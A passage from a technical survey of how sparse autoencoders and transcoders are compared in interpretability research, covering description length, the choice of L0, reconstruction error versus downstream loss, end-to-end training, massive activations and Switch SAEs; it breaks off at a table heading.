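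In the four-layer example, this sum counts a latent once for each layer it writes to, giving 40 for the per-layer transcoder and 100 for the cross-layer transcoder with 10 latents per layer. Counting active parameters gives another ratio. If each direction consists of *d* numbers, the per-layer transcoder's active latents use 80*d* parameters, and the cross-layer transcoder's use 140*d*, for 40 input directions and 100 output directions. The cross-layer transcoder therefore has as many active parts as the per-layer one if the unit is a latent, 1.75 times as many if it is a parameter, and 2.5 times as many if each latent is counted once per layer it writes to.

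### Counting bits

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose measuring an explanation by its description length, the number of bits needed to send it to someone else. The receiver gets the decoder once. After that, the sender only has to specify, for each token, which latents are active and how strongly. Picking out one latent from a dictionary of *D* takes $\log_2 D$ bits, and giving its value takes *B* bits, so

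$$\text{description length} \lesssim L0\,(B + \log_2 D).$$

The decoder takes up bits too, but its share per token shrinks as the dataset grows.

Two SAEs with equal L0 can differ considerably on this measure. Identifying a latent takes 12 bits in a dictionary of 4,096 and 16 bits in a dictionary of 65,536, so 50 active latents take 600 bits per token in the first and 800 in the second. A code that ignores the order of the latents could save about 214 bits for each SAE, which would leave the gap at 200 bits. Without that saving, and with 7 bits for each activation value, the totals are 950 and 1,150 bits. To match the narrow SAE's total, the wide one could have only about 41 active latents.

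These totals are upper bounds, because an efficient code uses shorter names for common latents and gives dead latents no names. The share of dead latents varies greatly between designs. In the experiments by Zhuo and colleagues, 41.2 percent of the JumpReLU transcoder's latents were dead, compared with about 3 percent for the TopK versions. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports an SAE with 89.4 percent dead latents after its dictionary was tripled at the same L0. Naming one of the live latents in that SAE takes about 3.2 fewer bits than if all its latents were live.

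Description length also rules out the trick, mentioned earlier, of giving every activation vector its own latent. Ayonrinde and colleagues start from a public SAE for GPT-2 with an L0 of 65 and a width of 25,000. At 7 bits per value, it needs 1,405 bits per token, whereas sending all 768 numbers of the activation vector would take 5,376. They then imagine an SAE with a separate latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, which has an L0 of 1, and report that it needs 13,993 bits. That figure multiplies by 7 where their formula adds 7. The formula gives $7 + 128 \times \log_2 50{,}257$, or about 2,006 bits, which is still more than the public SAE needs, but by a much smaller margin. The comparison is also uneven because, as they acknowledge, the public SAE explains only 93 percent of the variance, while the two alternatives are exact.

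They also tried the idea on images of handwritten digits, training SAEs with different widths and L0 values but the same reconstruction error. Narrow SAEs with a high L0 learned small fragments of digits, while wide SAEs with a low L0 learned something close to whole digits copied from the data. The SAE with the shortest description had a width and L0 between these extremes, and its latents looked like pen strokes that could belong to several digits. One would hope for this result, but the judgment rests on looking at samples of latents, and digits are far simpler than a language model's activations.

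A lower L0 can even go with a longer description. Suppose concepts A and B each occur on 10 percent of tokens, independently, and so occur together on 1 percent. An SAE with one latent for each has an L0 of 0.2. Another SAE adds a third latent for the combination and switches the other two off whenever it is active, which lowers L0 to 0.19. The average number of bits needed to send whether a latent is active is its entropy, $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. The first SAE needs $2H(0.1) = 0.938$ bits and the second needs $2H(0.09) + H(0.01) = 0.954$, so the extra latent makes the description longer. If A and B occurred together on 9 percent of tokens, the second SAE would need only 0.598 bits, and the extra latent would make the description shorter. Adding the combination lowers L0 in both cases, so L0 can't be used to tell them apart.

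A description can be short but unreadable, like a compressed file, so Ayonrinde and colleagues also require that each latent make sense separately from the others. There is also more than one way to count description length. Under their scheme, an active latent takes the same number of bits whether it writes to one layer or four, because the receiver already has the decoder. The per-layer and cross-layer transcoders with 40 active latents therefore have equal description lengths if they have the same width. Braun and colleagues also describe their method as minimizing description length, but they count the machinery used on each input, which makes the cross-layer transcoder's description 2.5 times as long. The first count seems right for a reader who learns once what each latent does, and the second for a reader who has to trace its effects through the layers on each new input.

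Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that description length cannot be used to choose an L0 for a given width, because it is only comparable between SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction error. They are right about the simple bound, which is proportional to L0 when the width and the number of bits per value are fixed. The sparsest SAE that meets a given error limit then has the shortest description, so setting the limit in effect chooses the L0.

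### Whether an SAE has a correct L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 is not a free choice, though matched comparisons normally treat the shared L0 as one. The toy experiment described earlier, in which an incorrect SAE reconstructed better than the correct one, comes from this paper, and they explain this result with a two-direction example.

Suppose the data contain two directions at right angles, each with strength 1 when present. The first occurs alone on 40 percent of inputs, and both occur together on another 40 percent. The SAE has two latents but can activate only one at a time. If each latent points exactly along one direction, the SAE misses one direction whenever both are present, and the average squared error is 0.4. If the first latent is instead tilted toward the second direction, in proportions of 0.6 to 0.4, the error rises from 0 to 0.31 when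 the first direction is alone but falls from 1 to 0.08 when both are present, for an average of 0.15. Training therefore favors the tilted latent, which no longer corresponds to either direction.

They also trained SAEs on data with five directions, each present on 40 percent of inputs, so the correct L0 was 2. They started one SAE at the correct solution and limited it to an L0 of 1.8. When one direction tended to occur with the other four, the latents for those four each gained a positive component of it. When it tended not to occur with them, the component was negative. The latents did not mix directions when the directions were uncorrelated.

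The paper proves in general that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error if some inputs contain more directions than the SAE may activate. But this theorem doesn't fully explain the experiments. In its proof, tilting a latent toward the omitted direction always reduces the error, whether or not the two are correlated, so the theorem predicts positive mixing even in the two cases where the experiments found negative mixing or none. This difference may arise because the theorem assumes an SAE without bias terms, while a trained SAE can use its biases to absorb the average of the data. The experiments are therefore better evidence that correlation causes the mixing.

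Too high an L0 also caused mixing in the toy data but left many latents correct, whereas too low an L0 damaged all of them. The damage from a low L0 was hard to undo. The correct L0 was 11, and an SAE that began training at an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 learned the right directions, but one that began at 2 and went up to 11 still had many wrong directions at the end.

Nobody knows the correct L0 for language models, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for indirect signs of it. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with a width of 32,768 on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at many L0 values, and tested them on more than 100 tasks in which a probe detects a concept from a few latents. Performance peaked at an L0 of about 200. They also measured the average similarity between pairs of output directions. In the toy data, this similarity is lowest at the correct L0, because latents that absorb the same directions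 become similar. In both language models, it rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 under 100, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most are too sparse.

The case for a correct L0 is weaker in language models than in the toy data. At layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, the similarity is lowest somewhere in a long flat stretch, not at 200, so the estimate depends on where the curve bends. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that the measure is better at ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low than at finding the best one. A peak in probing also doesn't prove that about 200 concepts are active on a typical token, and other tasks favor other L0 values. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that the SAE with an L0 of 750 was too dense for some latents and too sparse for others. If so, no single L0 is correct for the whole dictionary.

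Even so, the results are a reason to distrust comparisons matched at a single low L0. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs behaved similarly at low L0, where both probed poorly, but JumpReLU was much better at high L0. Karvonen and colleagues recommend testing new SAEs at L0 values from 20 to 200, and probing performance peaked at about the upper end of that range.

The best L0 can also depend on the SAE's width. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 25 latents on the data with 50 true directions, the best L0 was about 7.6 rather than 11, because a narrow SAE has fewer directions to represent. If the same holds in language models, a narrow SAE and a wide one compared at the same L0 cannot both be at their best L0.

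### Two rules for equal sparsity

*ECG-InterpBench* (Duan and Qiu, 2026) tests whether a ranking stays the same when the rule for setting L0 changes. The benchmark ranks six medical models trained on electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) by how well SAEs can decompose their activations. It compares models rather than SAE designs, but the matching problem is the same.

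The SAEs had five widths, from 768 to 24,576. The main rule set L0 to 96 at every width. The alternative rule set it to one sixty-fourth of the width, which gives 12, 48, 96, 192 and 384. Under either rule, all six models had the same L0 at any given width, so both comparisons were matched. Duan and Qiu then compared the two rankings of the models at their middle layers using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Six models make 15 pairs, and each pair ordered differently in the two rankings lowers tau by about 0.13.

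| Quantity ranked | Median tau | Lowest tau | Pairs that changed places at the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1 of 15 |
| Average correlation of the best single latent with each clinical measurement | 0.73 | 0.60 | 3 of 15 |
| Share of the 49 measurements with a latent correlated at 0.20 or more | 0.87 | 0.47 | 4 of 15 |

The ranking on reconstruction barely depended on the rule. The ranking on concept coverage, in the last row, changed most at a width of 12,288, where the rules give an L0 of 96 and 192. Some of the reordering may reflect near ties. Averaged over all layers and widths under the main rule, the three models with the best coverage scored 0.806, 0.788 and 0.772, and a difference of one measurement changes a single SAE's coverage by 0.02. But a stable ranking on reconstruction clearly did not guarantee a stable ranking on concept coverage.

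The choice made an even larger difference in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026), which tested whether wider SAEs contain more latents that affect a model's output. Sarkar and Deka used gradients to estimate the effect of each latent in Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, then counted the latents whose estimated effect exceeded a fixed threshold. They set the threshold so that 2 percent of the latents in the narrowest SAE (328 of 16,384) passed.

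With the standard SAEs, whose L0 varies with width, the count grew by a factor of 88, from 328 to 28,801, as the width increased to about a million. With SAEs chosen to have similar L0 at every width, it grew by a factor of only 4.35, to 1,427. Sarkar and Deka treat the smaller figure as the real one, explaining that the wider standard SAEs have more latents active on each token, which inflates the estimated effects.

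They also report that the count dips at a width of 65,536 and that matching L0 made the dip smaller, but their published counts show the opposite. Without matching, the counts rise at every step (328, 407, 731, 4,516, 13,960 and 28,801). With matching, they fall from 328 to 240 and then to 171 at a width of 65,536, before rising to 532. So unequal L0 exaggerated the growth in the counts.

The matched figure also depends on the threshold. At matched L0, the count grew by a factor of 21.4 with a threshold one tenth as high, and by a factor of 3.1 with a threshold three times as high. Matching L0 equalized only the number of active latents. Identifying one latent takes up to 14 bits in the narrowest of these SAEs and up to 20 in the widest, so the widest can still need a longer description at equal L0.

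## Holding reconstruction error or downstream loss equal

At equal L0, one method can have lower activation error while another has a smaller increase in loss, as happened with BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. Researchers who hold error equal and compare sparsity or interpretability have to choose which of these measures to use, and their choice can also change which method does better.

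### Why the two errors disagree

Squared error adds up the errors in all directions of activation space, so an SAE that ignores a direction pays a cost equal to the variance along it. The cost to the model's predictions depends on how strongly later layers respond to that direction. Let $e = \hat{x} - x$ be the reconstruction error on one token. If $e$ is small, then

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^\top F e .$$

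The left side is the KL divergence, which measures how far apart the model's predicted probability distributions are with and without the reconstruction. The Fisher information matrix $F$ describes how sharply the predictions change as the activation moves in each direction. Squared error, $e^\top e$, weights all directions equally. If text followed the original model's predictions exactly, the KL divergence would equal the expected loss increase. Real text doesn't, so the loss increase can be negative even though KL divergence never is.

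Suppose activations vary along two independent directions, with a variance of 9 along the first and 1 along the second. Suppose also that the model is 100 times as sensitive to the second, so that $F$ has entries of 0.01 and 1. One SAE reproduces the first direction perfectly and ignores the second. Its FVU is 0.1 and its average KL divergence is 0.5. Another SAE does the opposite, with an FVU of 0.9 and a KL divergence of 0.045. The first SAE has a ninth of the second's reconstruction error but about 11 times its KL divergence.

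He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a milder disagreement in Qwen3-1.7B, an open model from Alibaba. They trained JumpReLU SAEs at target L0 values of 80 and 160 and averaged the results over all layers. Doubling L0 had little effect on the share of variance explained but generally improved the model's loss, so a comparison based only on variance explained would have made the extra 80 latents look nearly useless.

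The two errors often agree, but researchers have to measure both to know whether they do in a given case. Brzozowski and Chung, for example, reported that aligned training improved both explained variance and loss recovered.

### Training on the model's output

If an SAE's training loss is squared error, it may devote latents to directions that vary a lot and matter little. To avoid this, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on their effect on the model's output. They put the reconstruction into the model, as in a measurement of loss increase, and compared the resulting predictions $\hat{y}$ with the original predictions $y$. The model's own weights stayed fixed. The training loss for this end-to-end SAE is

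$$\mathcal{L}_{e2e} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi\,\|f(x)\|_1 ,$$

where $\phi$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. Nothing in this loss requires the reconstruction to resemble the original activation.

An SAE could therefore produce the right predictions by sending the computation along a different route through the later layers. To discourage this, Braun and colleagues also trained a downstream variant. It adds a penalty for changing the activations of later layers:

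$$\mathcal{L}_{down} = \mathcal{L}_{e2e} + \frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\|\hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)}\|_2^2 .$$

Here $l$ is the layer with the SAE, $L$ is the number of layers, and $a^{(k)}$ and $\hat{a}^{(k)}$ are the activations at layer $k$ without and with the SAE. The sum leaves out layer $l$, so the SAE can still drop information there if later layers don't use it.

They compared both designs with ordinary ReLU SAEs, which they call local, on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small. The table shows runs with similar loss increases. The last column gives the average length of the reconstruction as a fraction of the original activation's length, excluding the first token of each text.

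| Layer | Training | L0 | Loss increase | Relative length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Local | 73.5 | 0.016 | 0.98 |
| 2 | End-to-end | 33.4 | 0.020 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Downstream variant | 36.2 | 0.015 | 0.74 |
| 6 | Local | 69.4 | 0.144 | 0.92 |
| 6 | End-to-end | 27.5 | 0.145 | 0.31 |
| 6 | Downstream variant | 36.8 | 0.124 | 0.56 |
| 10 | Local | 162.7 | 0.122 | 0.91 |
| 10 | End-to-end | 62.3 | 0.131 | 0.15 |
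| 10 | Downstream variant | 70.2 | 0.144 | 0.32 |

At a similar loss increase, the local SAEs need roughly twice as many active latents or more. Some of the loss increases are matched only approximately. At layer 10, the downstream variant's is 18 percent higher than the local SAE's, which exaggerates its advantage in sparsity. But the local SAEs also do worse when L0 is held equal. Another local SAE at layer 10 had an L0 of 74.9 and a loss increase of 0.202, and the downstream variant has both a lower L0 and a lower loss increase. At layer 6, for L0 values between 50 and 300, both end-to-end designs had less than 45 percent of the local SAEs' loss increase.

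Activation error gives the opposite ranking. At layer 10, the end-to-end SAE's reconstructions have on average 15 percent of the original length, so even if they pointed in exactly the right direction, their squared error would be at least 72 percent of the original squared length. The model can still work with these shorter vectors because each layer rescales the residual stream before using it. The end-to-end reconstructions also point in less accurate directions than the local ones. The comparison disadvantages the end-to-end SAEs, because the runs are matched on loss and the local SAEs had more than twice as many latents to reconstruct with.

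The first principal component at layer 10, the direction along which the activations vary most, shows how the rankings differ. After the first token, the downstream variant reproduced it poorly, with a correlation of 0.26 between original and reconstructed values. Braun and colleagues then replaced the value along this direction in the original model with values from other texts, at every position but the first. The KL divergence was only 0.01, the lowest among the first 30 principal components. The local SAE reproduced the direction faithfully. It also had a cluster of 593 latents pointing partly away from that direction, in a region where the downstream variant had two latents.

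A matching output did not determine what the SAE learned. Two end-to-end SAEs trained with different random seeds learned quite different latents, and their reconstructions led to large activation errors at all later layers. The downstream variant learned similar latents across seeds, as the local SAEs did, and its errors at later layers were close to theirs. It is the better design for explaining how the model reaches its predictions, although it needs slightly more latents than the purely end-to-end version at layers 6 and 10.

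One objection is that the end-to-end SAEs were trained on nearly the same quantity that the comparison measures. Braun and colleagues reply that an explanation of a network should account for its performance, so researchers should optimize for that directly. This is a good reason to train on the output, but it doesn't make the increase in loss an independent test of whether the latents match features the model itself uses. The differences between seeds suggest that many different sets of latents can achieve low loss.

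The interpretability result also depended on which quantity was held equal. Braun and colleagues computed automated interpretability scores for about 200 latents per SAE. The table gives the downstream variant's average score minus the local SAE's, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Layer | Similar L0 | Similar loss increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.04) | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
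| 6 | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.05) | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.16) |
| 10 | 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.08) | 0.02 (−0.03 to 0.08) |

At similar L0, there is no detectable difference in interpretability. At similar loss, the downstream variant is more interpretable at two of the three layers, probably because it has about half as many active latents in those pairs and sparser SAEs tend to score higher. Both results are correct, but the second shows the benefit of a sparser SAE and provides little evidence about end-to-end training itself.

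### A short fine-tune

End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as local training in these experiments. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that most of the benefit is available much more cheaply. He trained SAEs on squared error as usual and changed the loss only for the last 25 million of 500 million tokens, to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\right),$$

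with $\alpha$ reset on every batch so that the two terms were equally large. This reduced the loss increase by 20 to 50 percent.

On Gemma 2 2B, the fine-tuned TopK SAEs matched or beat SAEs trained end to end at 40, 80 and 160 active latents. At 20 latents they did worse and had not finished converging. At 160, even SAEs trained on squared error alone matched or slightly beat those trained end to end. Braun and colleagues found a much larger advantage for end-to-end training, but they used ReLU SAEs, which suffer from shrinkage. Karvonen suggests that shrinkage leaves them more room to improve, so some of the large gain on GPT-2 Small may be specific to ReLU SAEs.

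A lower loss increase also doesn't necessarily mean better latents. Karvonen restricted the fine-tuning to a rank-two change in the SAE's weights and got more than half of the benefit. Small correction layers placed after an unchanged SAE gave about 60 percent of the benefit, and adding them to an already fine-tuned SAE gave almost no further benefit. These results suggest that squared-error training leaves a simple error that several methods can fix without finding new latents.

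Fine-tuning objectives that give nearly the same validation loss can still give different activation errors. Fine-tuning on KL divergence alone produced virtually the same validation loss as fine-tuning on a mixture of KL divergence and squared error, but a much larger squared error.

Equal loss did not imply equal performance on other tests either. Karvonen used SAEBench to compare SAEs trained end to end with SAEs trained on squared error that had similar cross-entropy. The end-to-end SAEs did notably worse on several tests, including one that checks whether editing latents can change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without changing others. One possible cause is that end-to-end training has to process whole passages in order, whereas ordinary training shuffles activations from many texts. Karvonen tested part of this explanation by fine-tuning with batches of 2 and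 of 32 passages, and the SAEBench scores barely changed. This is some evidence against the explanation, but it doesn't rule it out for SAEs trained end to end from the start.

### When one direction dominates the error

Some models produce a few enormous activation values on a few tokens, often the first token of a text, and other tokens attend heavily to these positions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that such values can make FVU almost meaningless as a measure of overall quality.

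The massive activations lie mostly along one direction, which becomes the first principal component. Let $w_1$ be its share of the total variance. The squared error splits into a part along this direction and a part at right angles to it, so

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{total} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{PC1} + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{content},$$

where the content FVU covers everything outside the first component. SAEs usually reconstruct the first component almost perfectly. The first term is then close to zero, and the content FVU is about $1/(1-w_1)$ times the total.

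In DINOv2-base, a vision model, the first component holds 96.2 percent of the variance. BatchTopK SAEs had a total FVU of 0.013, which looks excellent, but their content FVU was 0.343. The formula predicts 0.0131/0.0381, or 0.344. Delisle and Tan also tested a version that its developers had trained with extra "register" tokens, which remove most of the massive activations. On that version, the total FVU was 0.428, about 33 times as high, while the content FVU was 0.441, only 1.3 times as high.

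The same thing happens in language models. Each SAE in this table has 64 active latents, is four times as wide as the activation it reconstructs, and is placed in the middle of the model.

| Model | Variance in first component | Total FVU | Content FVU | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 0.115 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 0.081 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 0.0128 | 0.284 | 0.238 |
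| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 0.080 |

The Qwen SAEs have the lowest total FVU and the Gemma SAEs the highest, 180 times as large. But the Gemma SAEs leave a third less of the content unexplained than the Qwen SAEs do, and raise the loss by 30 percent less. An FVU of 0.01 may therefore reflect very different SAE quality in different models.

Even for a single SAE, total FVU depends on passage length. A public SAE for Pythia-160M had a total FVU of 0.024 on passages of 128 tokens and 0.119 on passages of 2,049 tokens, while its content FVU hardly changed, from 0.194 to 0.178. First tokens make up a larger share of short passages, and their variance is easy to explain. Two papers could report total FVUs for the same model that differ by a factor of five because of passage length alone.

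Some public SAEs don't have this problem. For Llama Scope, Google's Gemma Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, the content FVU was typically only 2 to 5 percent higher than the total FVU, partly because of how their developers normalize activations or choose tokens. For the newer Gemma Scope 2, it was typically about twice the total.

$w_1$ is the same for all methods compared on one model and one set of tokens. If every method reconstructs the first component almost perfectly, total and content FVU rank the methods identically. The rankings can reverse if a method handles that component differently. Delisle and Tan tested two such methods. Whitening rescales the activations before training so that the main directions have similar variance, and undoes the rescaling afterwards. Bypass removes the first component before training and adds it back to the reconstruction. To keep the budget equal, they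 counted the component as one of bypass's 64 coefficients, so bypass could use only 63 latents.

| Model | Training | Total FVU | Content FVU | Loss with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Standard | 0.00040 | 0.323 | 2.505 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Whitening | 0.00096 | 0.196 | 2.465 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Bypass | 0.00025 | 0.202 | 2.465 |
| GPT-2 | Standard | 0.00435 | 0.137 | 4.114 |
| GPT-2 | Whitening | 0.00492 | 0.134 | 4.136 |
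| GPT-2 | Bypass | 0.00428 | 0.134 | 4.116 |

On Qwen, a researcher who relied on total FVU would have rejected the better SAE. Whitening makes total FVU 2.4 times as high, but it lowers content FVU by 39 percent and the model predicts better. About three quarters of the whitened SAE's error lies along the first component, where it evidently does little harm.

Content FVU isn't a safe replacement, though. On GPT-2, whitening slightly improves content FVU but worsens both the loss and total FVU. Whitening and bypass have almost the same content FVU there, but their losses differ by 0.02. Removing the first component corrects for one direction that has too much weight in the squared error, but the other directions are still weighted by their variance.

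Two SAEs can also match on L0, total FVU and content FVU but differ in how consistently their most important latents reappear across training seeds. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the loss rose when they deleted each one, then checked whether the top 50 reappeared in SAEs trained with other seeds. For standard TopK SAEs on GPT-2, only 6.4 percent reappeared. Adding a small penalty on activation values to the training loss raised this to 94.9 percent, while L0 went from 64.0 to 63.5 and content FVU from 0.1394 to 0.1387. An SAE can rebuild the dominant direction from many different groups of latents whose other components cancel out, all with the same reconstruction error. The penalty favors latents that point along the direction itself, because they need smaller activation values.

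### SAEs against transcoders

Researchers can replace an MLP's output with the reconstruction from either an SAE or a transcoder and compare the resulting increases in loss. The transcoder's task is harder because the SAE receives the vector it has to reproduce.

Despite this handicap, Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders matched or beat SAEs on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B when they plotted loss against L0. They trained both with ReLU, using a range of sparsity penalties for each. The gap seemed to widen with model size.

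But the tuning favored transcoders. Dunefsky and colleagues chose the learning rate by testing several values on transcoders, then used the same rate for SAEs because they lacked the compute for a second search. They acknowledge that better settings might have put the SAEs ahead. The SAE points may therefore lie off the SAEs' true frontier, so the experiment is better evidence that transcoders need not lose much accuracy than that they are more accurate.

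They also rated 50 random latents from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both at layer 15 of Pythia-410M, without knowing which of the two each latent came from. They found 41 of the transcoder's latents interpretable and 38 of the SAE's, a difference that could easily be chance. Among the interpretable latents, 16 of the SAE's and 6 of the transcoder's responded to a single token regardless of context. For this test they used an SAE trained on the MLP's input, so that both dictionaries read the same vectors.

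Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) reached a much stronger conclusion in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*. They trained TopK versions of both, at equal width and equal *k* (the number of active latents), and added a third design. Their skip transcoder has an extra matrix that carries the input straight to the output:

$$\hat{y}(x) = W_{dec}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}) + W_{skip}\,x + b_{dec} .$$

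The next table gives the average fuzzing score (chance is 50) and the loss increase, both in percent. Dashes mark transcoders with no reported result.

| Model | *k* | Fuzzing: SAE | Fuzzing: transcoder | Fuzzing: skip | Loss: SAE | Loss: transcoder | Loss: skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 74.6 | 85.4 | 86.4 | 1.10 | 1.23 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 86.9 | 0.79 | 1.46 | 0.59 |
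| Pythia-410M | 32 | 78.4 | – | 89.5 | 0.49 | – | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 77.2 | – | 85.7 | 1.50 | – | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 80.5 | – | 84.6 | 1.60 | – | 0.53 |

On Pythia-160M with 32 active latents, the plain transcoder is easier to interpret than the SAE but increases the model's loss slightly more. The skip transcoder does best on both measures. The plain transcoder achieves 10.8 points of the skip transcoder's 11.8-point gain in fuzzing score over the SAE, but the advantage in loss comes entirely from the skip path. For the three larger models, the effects of the transcoder and the skip path can't be separated because results for plain transcoders are missing.

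Even at equal loss, the SAE would probably be less interpretable than the transcoder. As *k* falls from 64 to 32, the SAE's loss increase rises from 0.79 to 1.10 percent and its fuzzing score rises by 2.8 points. If this trend continued, an SAE sparse enough to match the plain transcoder's loss increase of 1.23 percent would score about 76, still far below the transcoder's 85.4, though this is a rough estimate from two points. The transcoder's numbers also look odd, since doubling its active latents raised its loss increase from 1.23 to 1.46 percent. A transcoder with more active latents should do at least as well, so the run at 64 is probably badly trained.

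A more serious problem is that the SAEs in this comparison read the MLP's output, while the transcoders read its input. The gap in fuzzing scores could come from where the latents read rather than from the task of predicting the MLP's output. When Dunefsky and colleagues gave both dictionaries the same input, the difference in interpretability was small, but 50 latents from each are too few to settle the question. An SAE on the MLP's input, scored with the same fuzzing procedure, would be the right control. Testing whether either kind of latent corresponds to the MLP's actual mechanism is a separate problem that requires neurons whose function researchers already know.

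The skip transcoder's lower loss is hard to interpret as a result at equal sparsity, because L0 doesn't count the skip path. Activations in Pythia-160M have 768 dimensions, so the skip matrix has 768 × 768, or about 590,000, parameters, all of which are used on every token. The 32 active latents use 32 × 2 × 768, or about 49,000, so the skip path uses 12 times as many parameters. It can also have a rank of up to 768, compared with 32 for the latents. The fuzzing score doesn't cover the skip path either, because it is computed only on a sample of latents.

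Until someone explains what the skip path does, a lower loss increase doesn't show that the latents explain more of the model. Paulo and colleagues leave that analysis to future work. The skip path is a single linear map, the same for every input, so it is easier to study than an MLP, and methods for tracing circuits may be able to handle it. It would help to report how well a linear map alone can replace the MLP, and to credit the latents only with the improvement beyond that.

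Giving the SAE a skip path as well would not make the comparison fair. The SAE's target is its own input, so setting $W_{skip}$ to the identity matrix would reconstruct it perfectly with an L0 of 0. A proposal by Paulo and colleagues has a similar problem. They point out that adding the identity matrix to a skip transcoder's skip path turns it into a "residual stream transcoder", which would predict the residual stream after the MLP from the residual stream before it. Most of that vector would pass through unchanged, and the only error would come from one MLP's contribution. Such a transcoder could easily have a lower FVU than a residual-stream SAE at equal L0, even though its latents describe only what a single MLP adds and the SAE's latents have to describe everything in the stream.

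## Holding width, parameters, data or compute equal

Researchers can also match two methods on the resources they use. There are at least five ways to measure resource use, and two SAEs that are equal on one measure can differ a hundredfold on another. In the table, *M* is the width, *d* is the number of dimensions in an activation, and *T* is the number of training tokens.

| Budget | What it counts | Dense SAE |
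|---|---|---|
| Width | Latents in the dictionary | *M* |
| Parameters | Learned numbers to store | about 2*Md* |
| Training tokens | Activations processed in training | *T* |
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations in training | about 12*MdT* |
| Compute per use | Operations to encode and reconstruct one token | about 4*Md* |

The encoder and decoder each have *Md* weights. Running them on a token takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, and training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic. An SAE with 24,576 latents on GPT-2 Small, where *d* is 768, therefore has about 38 million parameters. It takes about 75 million operations per token to run and 226 million to train. These operation counts exclude running the language model to produce the activations.

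If two SAEs share the same dense design, matching their width and number of training tokens makes all five budgets equal. When the designs differ, matching width and tokens can leave the other budgets unequal, which is why Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave ReLU SAEs extra latents when comparing them with Gated SAEs.

### Switch SAEs at equal compute and at equal width

*Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) splits an SAE into *N* smaller TopK SAEs, called experts. A small extra layer, the router, sends each activation to only one expert. Training then takes about 12*Md*/*N* operations per token, where *M* is the total number of latents. The saving is useful because the encoder is the bottleneck in a well-optimized TopK SAE. The decoder can skip inactive latents, but the encoder has to compute all *M* values to find the largest.

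"Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders" compares Switch SAEs with ordinary ones in two ways. Both comparisons use the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, about 820 million training tokens, and L0 values from 8 to 128.

| | TopK | Switch, equal compute | Switch, equal width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1 | 2 to 8 | 16 to 128 |
| Latents per expert | 24,576 | 24,576 | 1,536 to 192 |
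| Latents in total | 24,576 | 49,152 to 196,608 | 24,576 |
| Compute per token, relative to TopK | 1 | about 1 | 1/16 to 1/128 |
| Squared error and loss recovered, relative to TopK | – | better | worse |

At equal compute, Switch SAEs beat TopK, Gated and ReLU SAEs on both measures, and adding experts improved them further. At equal width, they did worse than TopK SAEs on both measures but mostly better than Gated and ReLU SAEs. In separate runs with an L0 of 32, Switch SAEs often reached the same error as TopK SAEs with about a tenth of the compute.

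The first comparison supports the claim that a Switch SAE reaches a lower error for a fixed training budget. It doesn't show that routing is a better way to represent activations, and the second comparison suggests that it is slightly worse. Routing adds latents with little extra compute, but they still have to be stored and interpreted, and each expert trains on only about 1/*N* of the tokens.

In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) object to comparing error between SAEs of different widths. A wider SAE has more latents to choose from, so its code for each token can carry more information, which makes a low error easier to reach. This objection barely applies to the equal-compute comparison. All the active latents in a Switch SAE come from one expert, so with eight experts it takes 3 bits per token to name the expert, and then each latent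 takes as many bits to name as in the TopK SAE. At equal width, the Switch SAE's code is shorter, which accounts for some of its extra error. With 16 experts and an L0 of 64, it saves 4 bits per latent and uses 4 bits to name the expert, for a net saving of 252 bits per token.

How much routing worsens results also depends on the site. The next table compares TopK SAEs with eight-expert Switch SAEs at equal width and an L0 of 64.

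| Site | FVU: TopK | FVU: Switch | Loss recovered: TopK | Loss recovered: Switch |
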